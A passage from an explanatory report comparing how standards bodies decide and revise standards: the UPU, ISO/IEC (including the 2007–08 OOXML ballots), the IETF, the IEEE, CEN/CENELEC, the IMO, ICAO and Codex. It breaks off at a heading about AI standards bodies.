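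The United States lost the vote but got most of what it wanted. The majority that defeated Option B could not make the United States stay, and if the country had left, every postal service that sent mail there would have needed another arrangement. Leaving would have hurt the United States too, which gave it a reason to accept limits on its rates. Each member has an equal vote in the Congress, but a threat to leave has more influence when it comes from a country that receives a great deal of the world's mail.

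### How a technical standard advances

The Union sets technical standards through a separate procedure. Its Standards Board, which is open to all members of the Postal Operations Council, writes specifications for things like barcodes, labels and electronic messages. These standards are voluntary unless the Union's regulations make them mandatory. According to the Union's guide to the board, regulations set out what postal operators must do, and standards describe how to do it (UPU, 2025).

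Each standard has a status that tells users how far they can rely on it. *General information on UPU standards*, by UPU (2024), sets out the requirements:

| Status | Meaning | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| P | Approved idea for a standard | Postal Operations Council |
| 0 | Complete draft, ready for testing | Standards Board, by consensus or two-thirds of its members |
| 1 | Tested draft, ready for use in operations | Standards Board, by consensus or two-thirds of its members |
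| 2 | Approved standard, stable and in use by several parties | Standards Board by formal vote, then Postal Operations Council |
| S | Superseded; new users should adopt its replacement | Standards Board, under the rules for the standard's current status |
| W | Withdrawn; nobody should use it | Standards Board by formal vote, and the council too if the standard had reached Status 2 |

A draft reaches Status 1 only after tests in real or simulated postal operations. The board has to see who took part, what criteria they applied and what results they obtained. For Status 2, it looks at who uses the standard and how stable it has been. If an updated standard no longer meets the requirements for its status, the board moves it to a lower status.

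To pass the vote for Status 2, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the board's members, and fewer than a quarter of the votes cast can be against it. Suppose the board has 36 members, of whom 24 vote yes, eight vote no and four are absent. The proposal has two-thirds support, but it fails because eight is a quarter of the 32 votes cast. If one of the eight opponents had also been absent, it would have passed. An opponent's absence can therefore help a proposal that already has two-thirds support.

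### The history of S10

The 13-character code on a registered letter or a parcel follows standard S10. The code has two letters for the type of service, eight digits, a check digit and two letters for the country. The version history in UPU (2026) shows that the standard moved backwards as well as forwards.

An older standard, S2, covered barcodes for postal items from 1996. The board declared it superseded by S10 in February 2004 and withdrew it in April 2013, so users had nine years to switch. S10 also dates from 1996, when it had Status 2 for express mail and Status 1 for other items. In 2004 the board split it into five parts with different statuses. The part on special letter products fell from Status 1 to Status 0 a year later, when the board moved that part's barcode specifications to another standard.

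The board merged the five parts in June 2009 and returned the combined text to Status 0. The standard reached Status 1 in October 2010. That version recommended waiting at least 24 months before reusing a code and dropped the standard's own rules on mandatory use. The standard reached Status 2 in May 2011 with no further substantive changes.

Other standards have taken much longer. The main part of S18, which covers machine-readable tags on letters, became a working draft in 1996 and an approved standard only in 2021. S33, a draft on digital certificates for postal services, stayed at Status 0 from 1999 until the board withdrew it in May 2026. The statuses have no deadlines, so a draft can wait for years until postal operators test it or the board withdraws it.

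### Why code lists are separate

Many postal standards rely on lists of codes. For example, an electronic message might use a short code for the sorting centre that sent a bag of mail, so the receiving computer needs a current list of centres. The UPU keeps these lists in a separate database and offers a mailing list for users who want to hear about changes.

Standard S34, for example, sets out how to register an international sorting centre and assign its code. The register itself is kept separately, as code list 108. When a country opens a new centre, the UPU can add it to the list without changing S34. If the register were part of the standard, each new centre would need a new version of the text and a decision by the board, which meets only three or four times a year. Several standards can also use the same codes without each keeping its own copy. The approach could suit AI test sets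 that need frequent replacement.

The list of two-letter codes for types of service is part of the text of S10, so the board had to update the standard itself in 2014 to add a range for e-commerce parcels, and again in May 2026 for a proof-of-delivery service. The version history still lists the 2026 text as version 12, while the catalogue from UPU (2026), issued on the same day, lists version 13. For the address standard, S42, the board instead moved some of the address components out of the text and into code list 210 in 2017.

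The UPU avoids keeping its own list if another organisation already maintains a suitable one. In 2013 it withdrew its standards for airport, airline and country codes. Users now take airport and airline codes from the International Air Transport Association and country codes from ISO.

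## How do ISO and IEC approve and revise a standard?

ISO and IEC adopt international standards by a vote of their national bodies. A committee first works on a draft until its chair judges that the members have reached consensus. The draft then normally goes through two ballots. To pass each, it needs two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against it. After publication, the committee reviews the standard by a date it chooses, at most five years away for a first edition.

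ISO and IEC approve and revise standards under the 21st edition of the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), in force since 5 October 2026. Until then, ISO, IEC and their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, each had its own supplement of rules. The *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (ISO/IEC, 2023) included a separate annex on voting and two special routes for turning outside documents into standards. The new edition replaces all three supplements, as ISO/IEC JTC 1 announced in its *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026). JTC 1, which includes the subcommittee on AI, now follows the same procedure as other ISO and IEC committees.

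### Who takes part and who votes

Each national body chooses how involved to be in each committee. A participating member (P-member) must vote on every question the committee formally puts to a vote and contribute to meetings. An observing member (O-member) receives the documents and can comment and attend meetings. A national body can also choose not to join a committee. Every national body can vote on the two late drafts, the enquiry draft and the final draft, even if it has not joined the committee.

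Each country has one vote. In JTC 1, a country's ISO and IEC members may be different organisations. If both want to take part, they send a single delegation, and one of them handles the country's comments and votes.

A P-member can lose its status by neglecting its duties. If it fails to vote on a proposal, an enquiry draft or a final draft, the organisation's chief executive sends it a reminder. If it does not give a satisfactory answer within four weeks, it becomes an O-member. The same happens if it misses two meetings in a row and has no experts in the technical work. It can become a P-member again after 12 months. Abstaining counts as taking part, so a national body with no opinion can keep its status by abstaining each time.

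Outside organisations can join the work as liaisons, but they have no vote. Category A liaisons contribute to a whole committee and can appoint experts and propose new standards. Category B is for intergovernmental organisations that want to stay informed. Category C liaisons work in a single working group, the small team that writes a draft. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve each applicant. Applicants must be non-profit organisations, so a company cannot become a liaison itself, though its trade association can.

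Companies have more influence through the experts in the working groups. P-members and Category A liaisons appoint these experts, who act in a personal capacity. An engineer from a manufacturer, for example, does not represent her country or, formally, her employer. But her employer may well be paying for her time, and she may still see the problem as her employer does. The national bodies check the experts' work later, when they comment and vote.

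### From proposal to committee draft

| Stage | Document | Time for replies | What the document needs to advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and experts from at least four or five of them |
| Preparatory | Working draft | No fixed period | Consensus in the working group |
| Committee | Committee draft | 8 weeks, or up to 16 | Consensus among P-members, as judged by the chair |
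| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft | 6 weeks | The same as for the enquiry draft |

A national body, another committee, a Category A liaison, the committee's own secretariat or the organisation's management can propose a standard. The proposal needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting, and enough of those in favour must nominate experts to do the work. The minimum is four P-members in a committee of 16 or fewer, and five in a larger one. If the proposal wins the vote but too few of these members nominate experts, the proposer can ask for another four weeks to find them.

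A P-member that votes against a proposal must give a reason, or its vote does not count. If 12 P-members vote for a proposal and eight vote against, it fails with 60 per cent in favour. But if three of the eight give no reason, only 17 votes count, and the proposal passes with 71 per cent. The secretariat is not allowed to judge the quality of a reason, so a vote with a poor reason still counts.

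The working group then writes a working draft. When its experts agree on the text, the draft goes to the whole committee as a committee draft, and national bodies comment on it. The committee must respond to every comment, and may go through several drafts before the chair decides that the members agree. The chair can skip the committee draft stage if the experts already agree and skipping it would not harm consensus or quality.

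The central office automatically cancels a project that has not reached the enquiry stage within 30 months or the approval stage within 36 months. A planned International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. Time that laboratories spend comparing their results on a proposed test does not count toward these limits.

Some of these rules were different according to an older, undated guide on ISO's website. A simple majority of P-members could approve a proposal, and the vote on the final draft took two months, but the double test for the last two ballots was already the same.

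### Who decides that there is consensus

At the committee stage, the chair judges whether there is consensus, in consultation with the committee's secretary. Consensus requires the absence of "sustained opposition", which the Directives define narrowly. For their opposition to count as sustained, objectors must have stated their view at a minuted meeting and kept to it. They must also represent an important part of the interests concerned, and their view must be incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed.

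Suppose three national bodies object that a proposed temperature limit for kettle handles would rule out metal kettles. The chair first decides whether the three bodies represent an important part of the interests concerned. If not, the secretary records the objection and work continues. If they do, the chair must try in good faith to resolve it, perhaps with a different limit for metal handles. If the attempt fails, the committee can still go ahead despite the sustained opposition. If it is unclear whether members agree on a revised draft, approval by two-thirds of the P-members voting may be enough to advance it.

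This gives the chair considerable discretion. The chair has no vote and must set aside any national position, but the secretariat nominates the chair, and a national body runs the secretariat. The technical management board, which oversees all the committees of ISO or IEC, must approve a nominee to chair a technical committee. A nominee to chair a subcommittee needs the approval of two-thirds of the parent committee's P-members who vote. Nobody can chair the same committee for more than nine years. The 2026 edition encourages secretariats to consider candidates from other countries but doesn't require them to choose one.

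Because the chair can overrule objections, a single national body in an ISO committee can only delay a draft, whereas a single government can block one in the ITU's traditional approval process. The disadvantage is that a minority depends on the fairness of a chair it may not have chosen. If the chair dismisses its objection, the minority can appeal or try to defeat the draft in later ballots, where the chair's view of consensus no longer matters.

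### The double test

The enquiry draft goes to all national bodies for a 12-week vote. ISO calls it a draft International Standard (DIS), and IEC calls it a committee draft for vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast, including those of other national bodies, are against.

Suppose a committee has 30 P-members, of which 20 vote yes and 10 vote no. The draft just passes the first test, with exactly two-thirds in favor. If nobody else votes, it fails the second, because a third of all votes are against it. Ten yes votes from other national bodies would let it pass, because the 10 negative votes would then be exactly a quarter of the 40 cast, the maximum allowed.

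A draft can also fail when few national bodies oppose it. If 18 P-members vote yes, 12 vote no and 60 other national bodies all vote yes, only 13 per cent of the votes are negative, but the draft fails because only 60 per cent of the P-members' votes support it. Countries outside the committee can help to block a standard that most P-members want, but they cannot impose one on the members who worked on it.

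Abstentions do not count in either test, so a member that dislikes a draft has to vote against it to affect the result. This is not the case in the Universal Postal Union's votes on its Constitution.

A national body that votes against a draft standard has to give technical reasons, or its vote does not count. A country therefore cannot defeat a standard just by saying that it would hurt its industry. If it is unclear whether the comments are technical, the committee's secretary has two weeks to contact the national body, and if they cannot agree, the technical management board takes up the matter. A national body can vote yes without explaining why, but it cannot make that vote conditional on changes. If it finds the draft unacceptable as written, it has to vote no.

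If the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it passes but the committee wants technical changes, the chair can send the revised text out as a final draft, or hold one more enquiry vote lasting eight weeks. If it fails, the committee may revise it and try again, turn it into a lighter document or drop the project. Two P-members that disagree with the chair's choice can force a discussion at a meeting.

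The vote on the final draft lasts six weeks and uses the same double test. Nobody can change the technical content at this point. The committee keeps any comments for the next review, so a national body that finds a serious mistake must either vote no or accept the mistake for now.

### Lighter documents

A committee that cannot produce a full standard, or does not need one, has three other choices. They need less support, and only P-members vote on them.

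| Document | Purpose | Support needed to publish | Can it contain requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Specification | A subject still under development, or a draft standard that failed | Two-thirds of P-members voting | Yes |
| Publicly Available Specification | An urgent market need | More than half of P-members voting | Yes |
| Technical Report | Information, such as a survey or the reasons behind a standard | More than half of P-members voting | No |

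Each ballot lasts eight weeks. If 18 P-members vote yes and 12 vote no, the text can appear as a Publicly Available Specification, but not as a Technical Specification.

Starting work on a Technical Specification takes the same vote as starting work on a standard. A Publicly Available Specification or a Technical Report needs only a simple majority of the P-members voting, but as many P-members must supply experts as for a standard. If an outside organisation has already published a suitable document, the chair alone can start the ballot to adopt it as a Publicly Available Specification.

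A Technical Specification does not have to pass the quarter test, so a committee can use one to publish a draft that it supports but other countries oppose. Suppose P-members vote 22 to eight for a final draft, while other national bodies vote 12 to eight against it. The draft fails as a standard because 20 of the 50 votes are negative, which is more than a quarter. The committee could still publish it as a Technical Specification, since 73 per cent of its P-members support the text. But the specification would have less standing than a standard, and other committees could publish competing ones. None of these specifications may conflict with an existing International Standard.

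A Publicly Available Specification can last at most six years. The committee must then convert it into another kind of document, or the organisation withdraws it. Technical Specifications and Technical Reports have no maximum lifetime.

### From five-year reviews to stability dates

ISO used to hold a systematic review of each standard at least every five years, in which national bodies said whether to keep, revise or withdraw it. Many older pages still describe this rule. The 2026 Directives replace it with a stability date, given as a year. The committee expects the document to stay unchanged until the end of that year. IEC already used stability dates.

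The new approach to maintenance starts on 1 May 2027, almost seven months after the rest of the Directives take effect, according to a circular to committees (ISO, 2026). *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント*, a presentation for the Japanese Standards Association (濱岡, 2026), explains that until then, reviews already under way continue but no new ones start after 5 October 2026. When the presentation appeared in July 2026, national bodies were still waiting for ISO's detailed guidance.

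For a first edition, the stability date can be at most five years away. Each time the committee confirms the document without changes, it can set a new date up to 12 years later, and there is no limit on the number of confirmations. A standard published in 2027 might have a date of 2032. If the committee confirms it that year for the longest period, the next review is not due until 2044. Under the old rule, reviews would have been due in 2032, 2037 and 2042.

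The new system can therefore leave a standard without a scheduled review for much longer than the old one. It also gives committees more responsibility. They can schedule a review two years away for a subject that changes quickly, bring a review forward or start a revision at any time, so a standard with a 2032 review date may change before then. Whether the new rule keeps standards more current depends mostly on whether committees monitor them between reviews, which ISO acknowledges they will have to do more actively.

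At the start of each year, national bodies receive a list of the documents whose stability dates fall in that year, so they can consult people in their own countries. A working group or the secretariat then recommends whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw each one, and the committee decides.

### Changing a published text

A committee can start revising a standard without another proposal ballot if a simple majority of P-members voting approve, or two-thirds if the revision would widen the standard's scope. The new text then goes through the drafting and voting stages again. An amendment follows the same steps but opens only part of the standard to comment. After two amendments, the next change requires a new edition.

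The central office can issue a correction without a ballot if the text contains an accidental error or ambiguity that might lead someone to apply it wrongly or unsafely. For example, if the temperature limit for a kettle handle were 90 degrees because someone had mistyped 60, a correction could fix it. If the committee had agreed on 90 and later evidence showed that this burns people, the standard would need an amendment or a revision.

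Users can get urgent questions answered through a new procedure called clarification. For example, a test laboratory might ask whether "handle" includes the button that opens the lid. Once the responsible group accepts the question, it has four weeks to reply, and its answer cannot add or change a requirement.

When a standard needs frequent changes, the technical management board can appoint a maintenance agency to keep it up to date, and can authorise the agency to make some changes itself. A committee can also publish a standard as a database, for which the Directives have separate procedures. A standard can describe how to assign codes and other identifiers while a registration authority keeps the list, much as the Universal Postal Union keeps its register of sorting centres outside the standard.

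### Appeals

A national body that thinks a committee has acted wrongly has eight weeks to appeal. An appeal against a subcommittee goes to its parent committee, then to the technical management board, and then to the council board of ISO or IEC, whose decision is final.

A P-member can appeal a committee's decision by arguing that it broke the rules or that it harms international trade, safety, health or the environment. If the appeal concerns a proposal or a draft, it must also raise a question of principle or show that the content could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC, so losing a vote is not sufficient grounds. Work on the draft continues during the appeal, up to and including the final ballot, so a member cannot use an appeal to stall a vote.

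### The ballots on Microsoft's document format

In 2007 and 2008, a dispute over Microsoft's Office file format tested these rules. Microsoft wanted the format, which Office used for text documents, spreadsheets and presentations, to become an international standard. Governments had begun to ask for open formats, and ISO and IEC had approved a rival, OpenDocument, in 2006. Ecma International, an association of technology companies, adopted Microsoft's format and submitted it to JTC 1 under the fast-track procedure, which let an existing standard skip the early stages. The draft, DIS 29500, was about 6,000 pages long, and national bodies had five months to vote on it.

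Supporters wanted a public description of a format that people already used for a vast number of documents. Opponents, including IBM, argued that a second standard for the same purpose was unnecessary and that the text was too long to check in the time available. They also found mistakes. For example, the draft preserved an old spreadsheet bug that treated 1900 as a leap year.

National bodies voted twice on the same draft number, although the second time they were deciding whether to change their earlier votes:

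| | September 2007 | March 2008 | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-members in favour | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) | At least two-thirds |
| All votes against | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) | At most a quarter |
| Abstentions | 18 | 16 | Not counted |

The draft failed both tests in the first ballot. Of the 32 P-members voting, 17 were in favour, five fewer than required. Of all 69 votes cast, 18 were negative, one more than the one-quarter limit allows.

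The national bodies had sent more than 3,500 comments, many of them duplicates. Ecma proposed changes in response, and delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to settle the text. They had time to discuss only a small part of the roughly 1,000 proposed responses and decided most of the others in a written vote. National bodies then had 30 days to change their positions. Among the P-members, votes in favour rose by seven and votes against fell by seven, so the draft passed. Countries including Japan, Denmark and the United Kingdom moved from no to yes.

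In the months before the first ballot closed, 11 national bodies became P-members of JTC 1, bringing the total to 41. Nine of the 11 voted yes, and critics accused Microsoft of encouraging them to join for that purpose. They could have voted without joining, because every national body can vote on an enquiry draft. But becoming P-members made their votes count in the first test as well, where each was one of 32 votes instead of one of 69.

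However, the 11 countries that joined late did not decide either result. Without them, eight P-members would have voted for the draft in the first ballot and 14 against, or 36 per cent support. In the second ballot, two of the 11, Ecuador and Venezuela, voted no. Even if the other nine all voted yes, excluding all 11 would leave 15 P-members in favour and six against, or 71 per cent support.

There were also complaints about how national bodies reached their positions. In Sweden, some of Microsoft's business partners joined the national committee shortly before its vote. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support if they took part and voted yes. The company said this was an individual's mistake and that it had withdrawn the offer. The Swedish national body cancelled its yes vote because one participant had voted more than once, and it did not have time to hold a second vote.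 Microsoft accused IBM of leading a campaign against the draft.

Norway's national body voted yes in 2008 although most members of its expert committee were opposed. Under the Directives, national bodies are to take account of all relevant interests at home, but each decides how. People in a country can therefore dispute how it should have voted even when the votes were counted accurately in Geneva.

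The national bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. The management boards of ISO and IEC rejected the appeals in August 2008, and the standard was published in November.

ISO has since replaced the fast track with a new adoption process. It begins with a four-week ballot on whether to consider an outside document, which requires approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting. The document then goes to a 12-week enquiry vote under the double test. If it fails, or if the comments show that the text needs immediate changes, the adoption ends. The committee can still develop the document through the ordinary stages if the submitter chose that option at the start. A draft with as many problems as DIS 29500 would therefore probably have to go back to a working group rather than be repaired in a five-day meeting.

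A country can still join late, because its national body can become a P-member of any committee at any time. P-members' duty to vote may discourage a country from joining for one ballot and then ceasing to participate, but the country would lose its P-membership only after its vote on the draft had counted.

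## What other ways of deciding are in use?

When discussion fails, the ITU, the UPU, ISO and IEC hold a vote in which every country counts equally. By contrast, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) takes no votes, the IEEE lets engineers or companies vote, and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC give large countries more weight. At the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), amendments take effect unless enough governments object. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, can adopt a safety limit by a simple majority, and in 2012 it did so by 69 votes to 67.

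### Rough consensus at the IETF

The IETF writes the technical rules that computers follow when they exchange data over the internet. It has no members, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list, so there is no clear set of people entitled to vote. Working groups instead decide by "rough consensus", and the chair judges whether they have reached it. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), also known as RFC 7282, explains how a chair should make that judgment. It has the IETF community's support, but it is informational and does not bind any chair.

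Resnick advises chairs to ask who cannot live with a proposal, and why, because asking whether everyone likes it will mostly elicit preferences. The group then examines each technical objection. It may change the text, persuade the objector, or decide that the problem is real but not worth fixing. If it decides not to fix the problem, the chair has to be satisfied that the group understood the objection and weighed the consequences of leaving the text alone, and that the result still meets the work's technical requirements. The objector should also get a reasoned explanation. The chair can then declare rough consensus even if the objector still disagrees.

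Consensus depends on whether the group has answered the objection, not on how many people are on each side. Resnick imagines a group in which 100 people approve a protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network. If nobody replies to the warning, there is no consensus. There is also no consensus if the objectors are right but give up because they are tired of arguing, or if two camps each drop a valid objection to the other's proposal.

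In another of his examples, a participant loses an argument about an algorithm and gets 100 people, mostly colleagues, to write in support. The chair asks them whether they have any new information, and they don't reply. The chair can then declare rough consensus against them, although they far outnumber the active experts. In the ballots on Microsoft's document format, by contrast, the vote of a national body that had just joined counted as much as any other.

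At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against an option. The hum helps the chair decide where to start the discussion. A show of hands might give the impression that the group is voting, which humming avoids.

The system depends heavily on the chair's competence and fairness. Participants can appeal, and a technical error is always a valid ground, but Resnick admits that an appeal in the case of the 100 recruits would be extremely hard to sort out. There is also some disagreement about the rule itself, so two chairs could treat the same split differently. The IETF's older guidelines say that the "dominant view" should prevail, and that 51 per cent is too little for rough consensus and 99 per cent is more than enough. Resnick rejects the idea that percentages can determine consensus. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013), a comment on an earlier version of his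 text, objected that the draft changed the IETF's practice while claiming to clarify it.

The IETF revises a published standard by issuing a new document that updates or replaces it, rather than by editing the original. A steering group reviews the new document before it is published. Governments do not have to ratify the new version, and its use is voluntary.

### The IEEE's ballot

The IEEE forms a separate voting group for each proposed standard, from people who respond to an invitation and pay any fees. According to IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, the voters in a group are either all individuals or all organisations. Each voter states a category of interest in the subject, such as producer or user, and no category can make up more than a third of the group.

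The first ballot lasts at least 30 days. At least 75 per cent of the group must return a ballot, and the vote is invalid if 30 per cent or more of the returned ballots are abstentions. The draft then needs the support of 75 per cent of those who vote for or against it. As in ISO, a vote against the draft counts only if it comes with a comment.

Suppose a group has 100 members, of whom 80 return a ballot and 20 of those abstain. That leaves 60 votes, so the draft needs 45 in favour, and 16 objectors can stop it. If four more of the 80 abstained, abstentions would reach 30 per cent of returned ballots and the vote would be invalid.

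The working group must make a reasonable attempt to resolve every objection that comes with comments. It sends voters any substantive changes, the exact text of unresolved objections, and its replies. Voters have at least 10 days to respond and can change their votes, so a single engineer can bring a flaw to the whole group's attention. Once a draft has 75 per cent approval, new comments can cover only the changed text, anything the changes affect, and objections that are still open. This prevents people from reopening the whole draft each time, but someone who notices an unrelated flaw late may have to wait for the next revision.

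The limit on categories prevents manufacturers from passing a standard by themselves, but they can still block one. If all 100 members vote, 26 objections are enough, and manufacturers can hold 33 places. Individuals also choose their own category. In ballots of organisations, each voter must declare that it is not funding another participant to influence the result. A losing side can appeal, but the panel considers only whether the IEEE followed its procedures.

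Amendments go through the same kind of ballot and need the approval of the IEEE's standards board. For a very new technology, the IEEE can publish a trial-use standard, which expires after three years and cannot be amended. Users send in comments during the trial. The committee must hold a new ballot to turn the text into a full standard, which lasts ten years.

### Weighted votes in CEN and CENELEC

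CEN and CENELEC are federations of the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. CENELEC handles electrical subjects and CEN most others. When either adopts a European Standard, its members normally have six months to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Countries that voted against the standard usually have to do this too, so large countries have a reason to want more than one vote in 34.

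CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) sets two tests for each body. In CEN, at least 55 per cent of the votes must be in favour, and the countries in favour must have at least 65 per cent of the population of all countries that voted. CENELEC requires a simple majority of the votes and 71 per cent of the weighted votes, with weights ranging from three for Malta and Iceland to 29 for the largest countries. Neither body counts abstentions.

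If a draft fails, the votes of the "Blue-type" members are counted separately. These are the national bodies of the EU countries, Iceland and Norway. If the draft passes both tests among them, it is adopted after all.

The table shows the result if Germany, Türkiye and the United Kingdom vote against a CEN standard for ladders and the other 31 members vote for it. It also shows the result if the same three countries oppose an electrical standard in CENELEC.

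| Count | Members in favour | Weight in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEN, all members | 31 of 34 (91%) | 390.1 of 628.3 million people (62.1%) | Fails |
| CEN, Blue-type members | 28 of 29 (97%) | 372.7 of 456.2 million people (81.7%) | Passes |
| CENELEC, all members | 31 of 34 (91%) | 325 of 412 weighted votes (78.9%) | Passes |

The ladder standard passes on the second count. Germany's national body must adopt it despite voting no, because it binds all Blue-type members. The Swiss, Serbian and North Macedonian bodies must adopt it because they voted yes, but the Turkish and British bodies do not have to. The electrical standard passes on the first count, so it binds all 34 members, including the three that opposed it.

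Population matters less than these figures might suggest. If every member votes, 16 votes against are enough to fail CEN's first count, even if they come from the 16 least populous countries.

For standards that the European Commission has requested, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* gives the Blue-type members the final say, to comply with a 2022 EU regulation. Suppose Germany, France and Austria oppose a draft and everyone else supports it. Among all members, the countries in favour have 74.3 per cent of the population, enough for an ordinary standard. But among Blue-type members they have only 64.7 per cent, just under the threshold. The technical committee then discusses the draft and advises CEN's Technical Board. If the board cannot reach consensus, the Blue-type members decide by another weighted vote, which the three opponents would win if nobody changed sides. The European committee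 on AI standards follows this rule when it drafts standards for the AI Act. The rule may change, since CEN-CENELEC, in their annual report for 2025, described a revision of the underlying EU law as upcoming.

A European Standard goes through a 12-week enquiry and usually an eight-week final vote. Amendments follow the same steps, though the Technical Board can shorten them in urgent cases. While a standard is in preparation or in force, national bodies may not publish conflicting ones, an obligation known as standstill. This keeps standards consistent across the European market but can prevent a country from acting first on a danger it has discovered. The regulations therefore provide an urgent procedure of no more than four months for safety and health problems.

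### Tacit acceptance at the IMO

The IMO is the United Nations agency for shipping. Many older maritime treaties could be amended only if two-thirds of the parties formally accepted the change. The IMO explains that an amendment therefore normally needed more acceptances than the treaty had needed to enter into force, which caused long delays. For example, if a treaty had entered into force with 25 ratifications and later had 150 parties, an amendment would need 100 acceptances, many of them from governments with no particular reason to act quickly.

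The 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) treats silence as consent. The procedure is in Article VIII, which the legal database i-law reproduces in its *2004 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*.

The IMO circulates a proposed amendment at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it. All parties to the convention can take part. Adoption requires two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and at least a third of all parties must be present. Governments then have two years to object, unless the committee sets a different period of at least one year. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months after the objection period ends. The process can therefore take as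 little as two years from circulation.

No new ratification is necessary because each state agreed to this procedure when it joined the convention. A state that objects is not bound by the amendment, and a state that needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year. If a state objects, though, other countries no longer have to recognise its ships' certificates on the matters the amendment covers, which could cause those ships trouble in foreign ports. Other countries must still recognise the certificates of ships from a state with a temporary exemption.

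Governments used the procedure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In December 2002 a conference adopted new security rules for ships and ports. The IMO resolution set 1 January 2004 as the date of acceptance and 1 July 2004 as the date of entry into force, which was about 18 months after adoption and close to the minimum. Governments can also choose a slower schedule. The UK government's *Amendments Convention Safety of Life at Sea 1974* (2025) contains amendments that the committee adopted in November 2016 with an acceptance date of 1 July 2019.

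Tacit acceptance covers only the technical parts of SOLAS. Changes to the articles, or to the general provisions in Chapter I of the annex, need active acceptance by two-thirds of the parties and bind only those that accept. Tacit acceptance also means that governments have to follow the committee's work, because one that misses a deadline may be bound by a rule that nobody in its parliament has examined. The tonnage test gives countries with large ship registries, such as Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, more influence than they would have in a simple count of states.

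### Notified differences at ICAO

In civil aviation, most governments don't vote on international standards. Under the 1944 Convention on International Civil Aviation, ICAO's Council adopts standards on subjects such as pilot licensing and airworthiness. A standard needs the votes of 24 of the Council's 36 members, a two-thirds majority.

The Council then sends the standard to all 193 member states. It takes effect after three months, or later if the Council so decides, unless a majority of them register disapproval. A majority is 97 states, so a veto is much harder to organise than under SOLAS. Amendments follow the same procedure. As with SOLAS, states accepted the procedure when they joined, so they do not ratify each change.

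Article 38 of the convention makes this tolerable for the 157 states outside the Council. A state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard, or whose own rules differ from it, must notify ICAO of the difference. For an amendment, it must do so within 60 days of adoption. ICAO then informs the other members. A state can therefore follow most of a standard and declare an indefinite exception for the rest. It cannot do this over the high seas, where the same rules of flight apply to everyone.

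Countries must recognise each other's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates, but may refuse them if the requirements behind them are less strict than ICAO's minimum standards. The system relies on governments to report honestly on their own differences from those standards. Some report late or not at all, so a short list of differences may mean that a country complies or that it has not reported them.

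### The vote on ractopamine

The Codex Alimentarius Commission is run jointly by two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization. Its standards are voluntary, but they matter in trade disputes. Under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a country whose rules conform to a Codex standard is presumed to comply with the agreement. Stricter rules need a scientific justification.

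The Commission tries to adopt standards by consensus. If it can't reach one, a simple majority of the votes cast is enough. In July 2012 it used this rule to settle a dispute over limits on residues of ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. An international panel of scientists had concluded that residues within the proposed limits, such as 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, were safe. The United States and Brazil were among the countries that supported the limits, while the European Union and China opposed them. The EU's food safety authority had found the evidence too weak to set a safe intake, partly because the main human study had involved only six men.

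The limits passed by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so the limits needed 69 of the 136 votes, exactly the number they received. A two-thirds rule would have required 91.

The EU and China kept their bans after losing the vote. Russia, which also opposed the limits, began in December 2012 to demand proof that imported meat was free of ractopamine, and early the next year it stopped most imports of American meat. Some producers adapted to the importers' rules. In 2019 the meat companies Tyson and JBS USA announced that they would stop buying pigs raised on the drug, which made it easier to sell pork to China.

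The vote ended a years-long deadlock and gave exporting countries a stronger legal argument, but it could not make the importers accept the meat. They had already rejected the evidence for the limit, and a majority of two gave them no new reason to trust it.

### The rules compared

| Body | Who votes | What passes | Who can block | How an amendment takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Nobody; the chair judges consensus | A text whose technical objections the group has answered | Anyone with a valid objection that the group has not answered | The IETF publishes a new document, which is voluntary |
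| IEEE | Individuals or organisations in a balloting group | 75% of votes for or against, with a 75% return and under 30% abstentions | More than a quarter of those voting for or against | The standards board approves it; use is voluntary |
| CEN | National bodies | 55% of votes and 65% of population | Enough members to fail both counts; for standards the Commission requested, Blue-type members alone | National bodies adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards |
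| CENELEC | National bodies | A simple majority of votes and 71% of weighted votes | As in CEN | As in CEN |
| IMO (technical parts of SOLAS) | Parties to the convention | Two-thirds of those present and voting | After adoption, more than a third of parties, or parties with half of world tonnage | Six months after the objection period, except for states that object |
| ICAO | The 36 members of the Council | Two-thirds of the Council | After adoption, a majority of all member states | After at least three months; states can notify differences |
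| Codex | Member governments | Consensus, or failing that a simple majority of votes cast | Half of the votes cast | The Commission adopts it; use is voluntary, but it carries weight in trade law |

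## Which bodies set AI standards and compare AI evaluations today?

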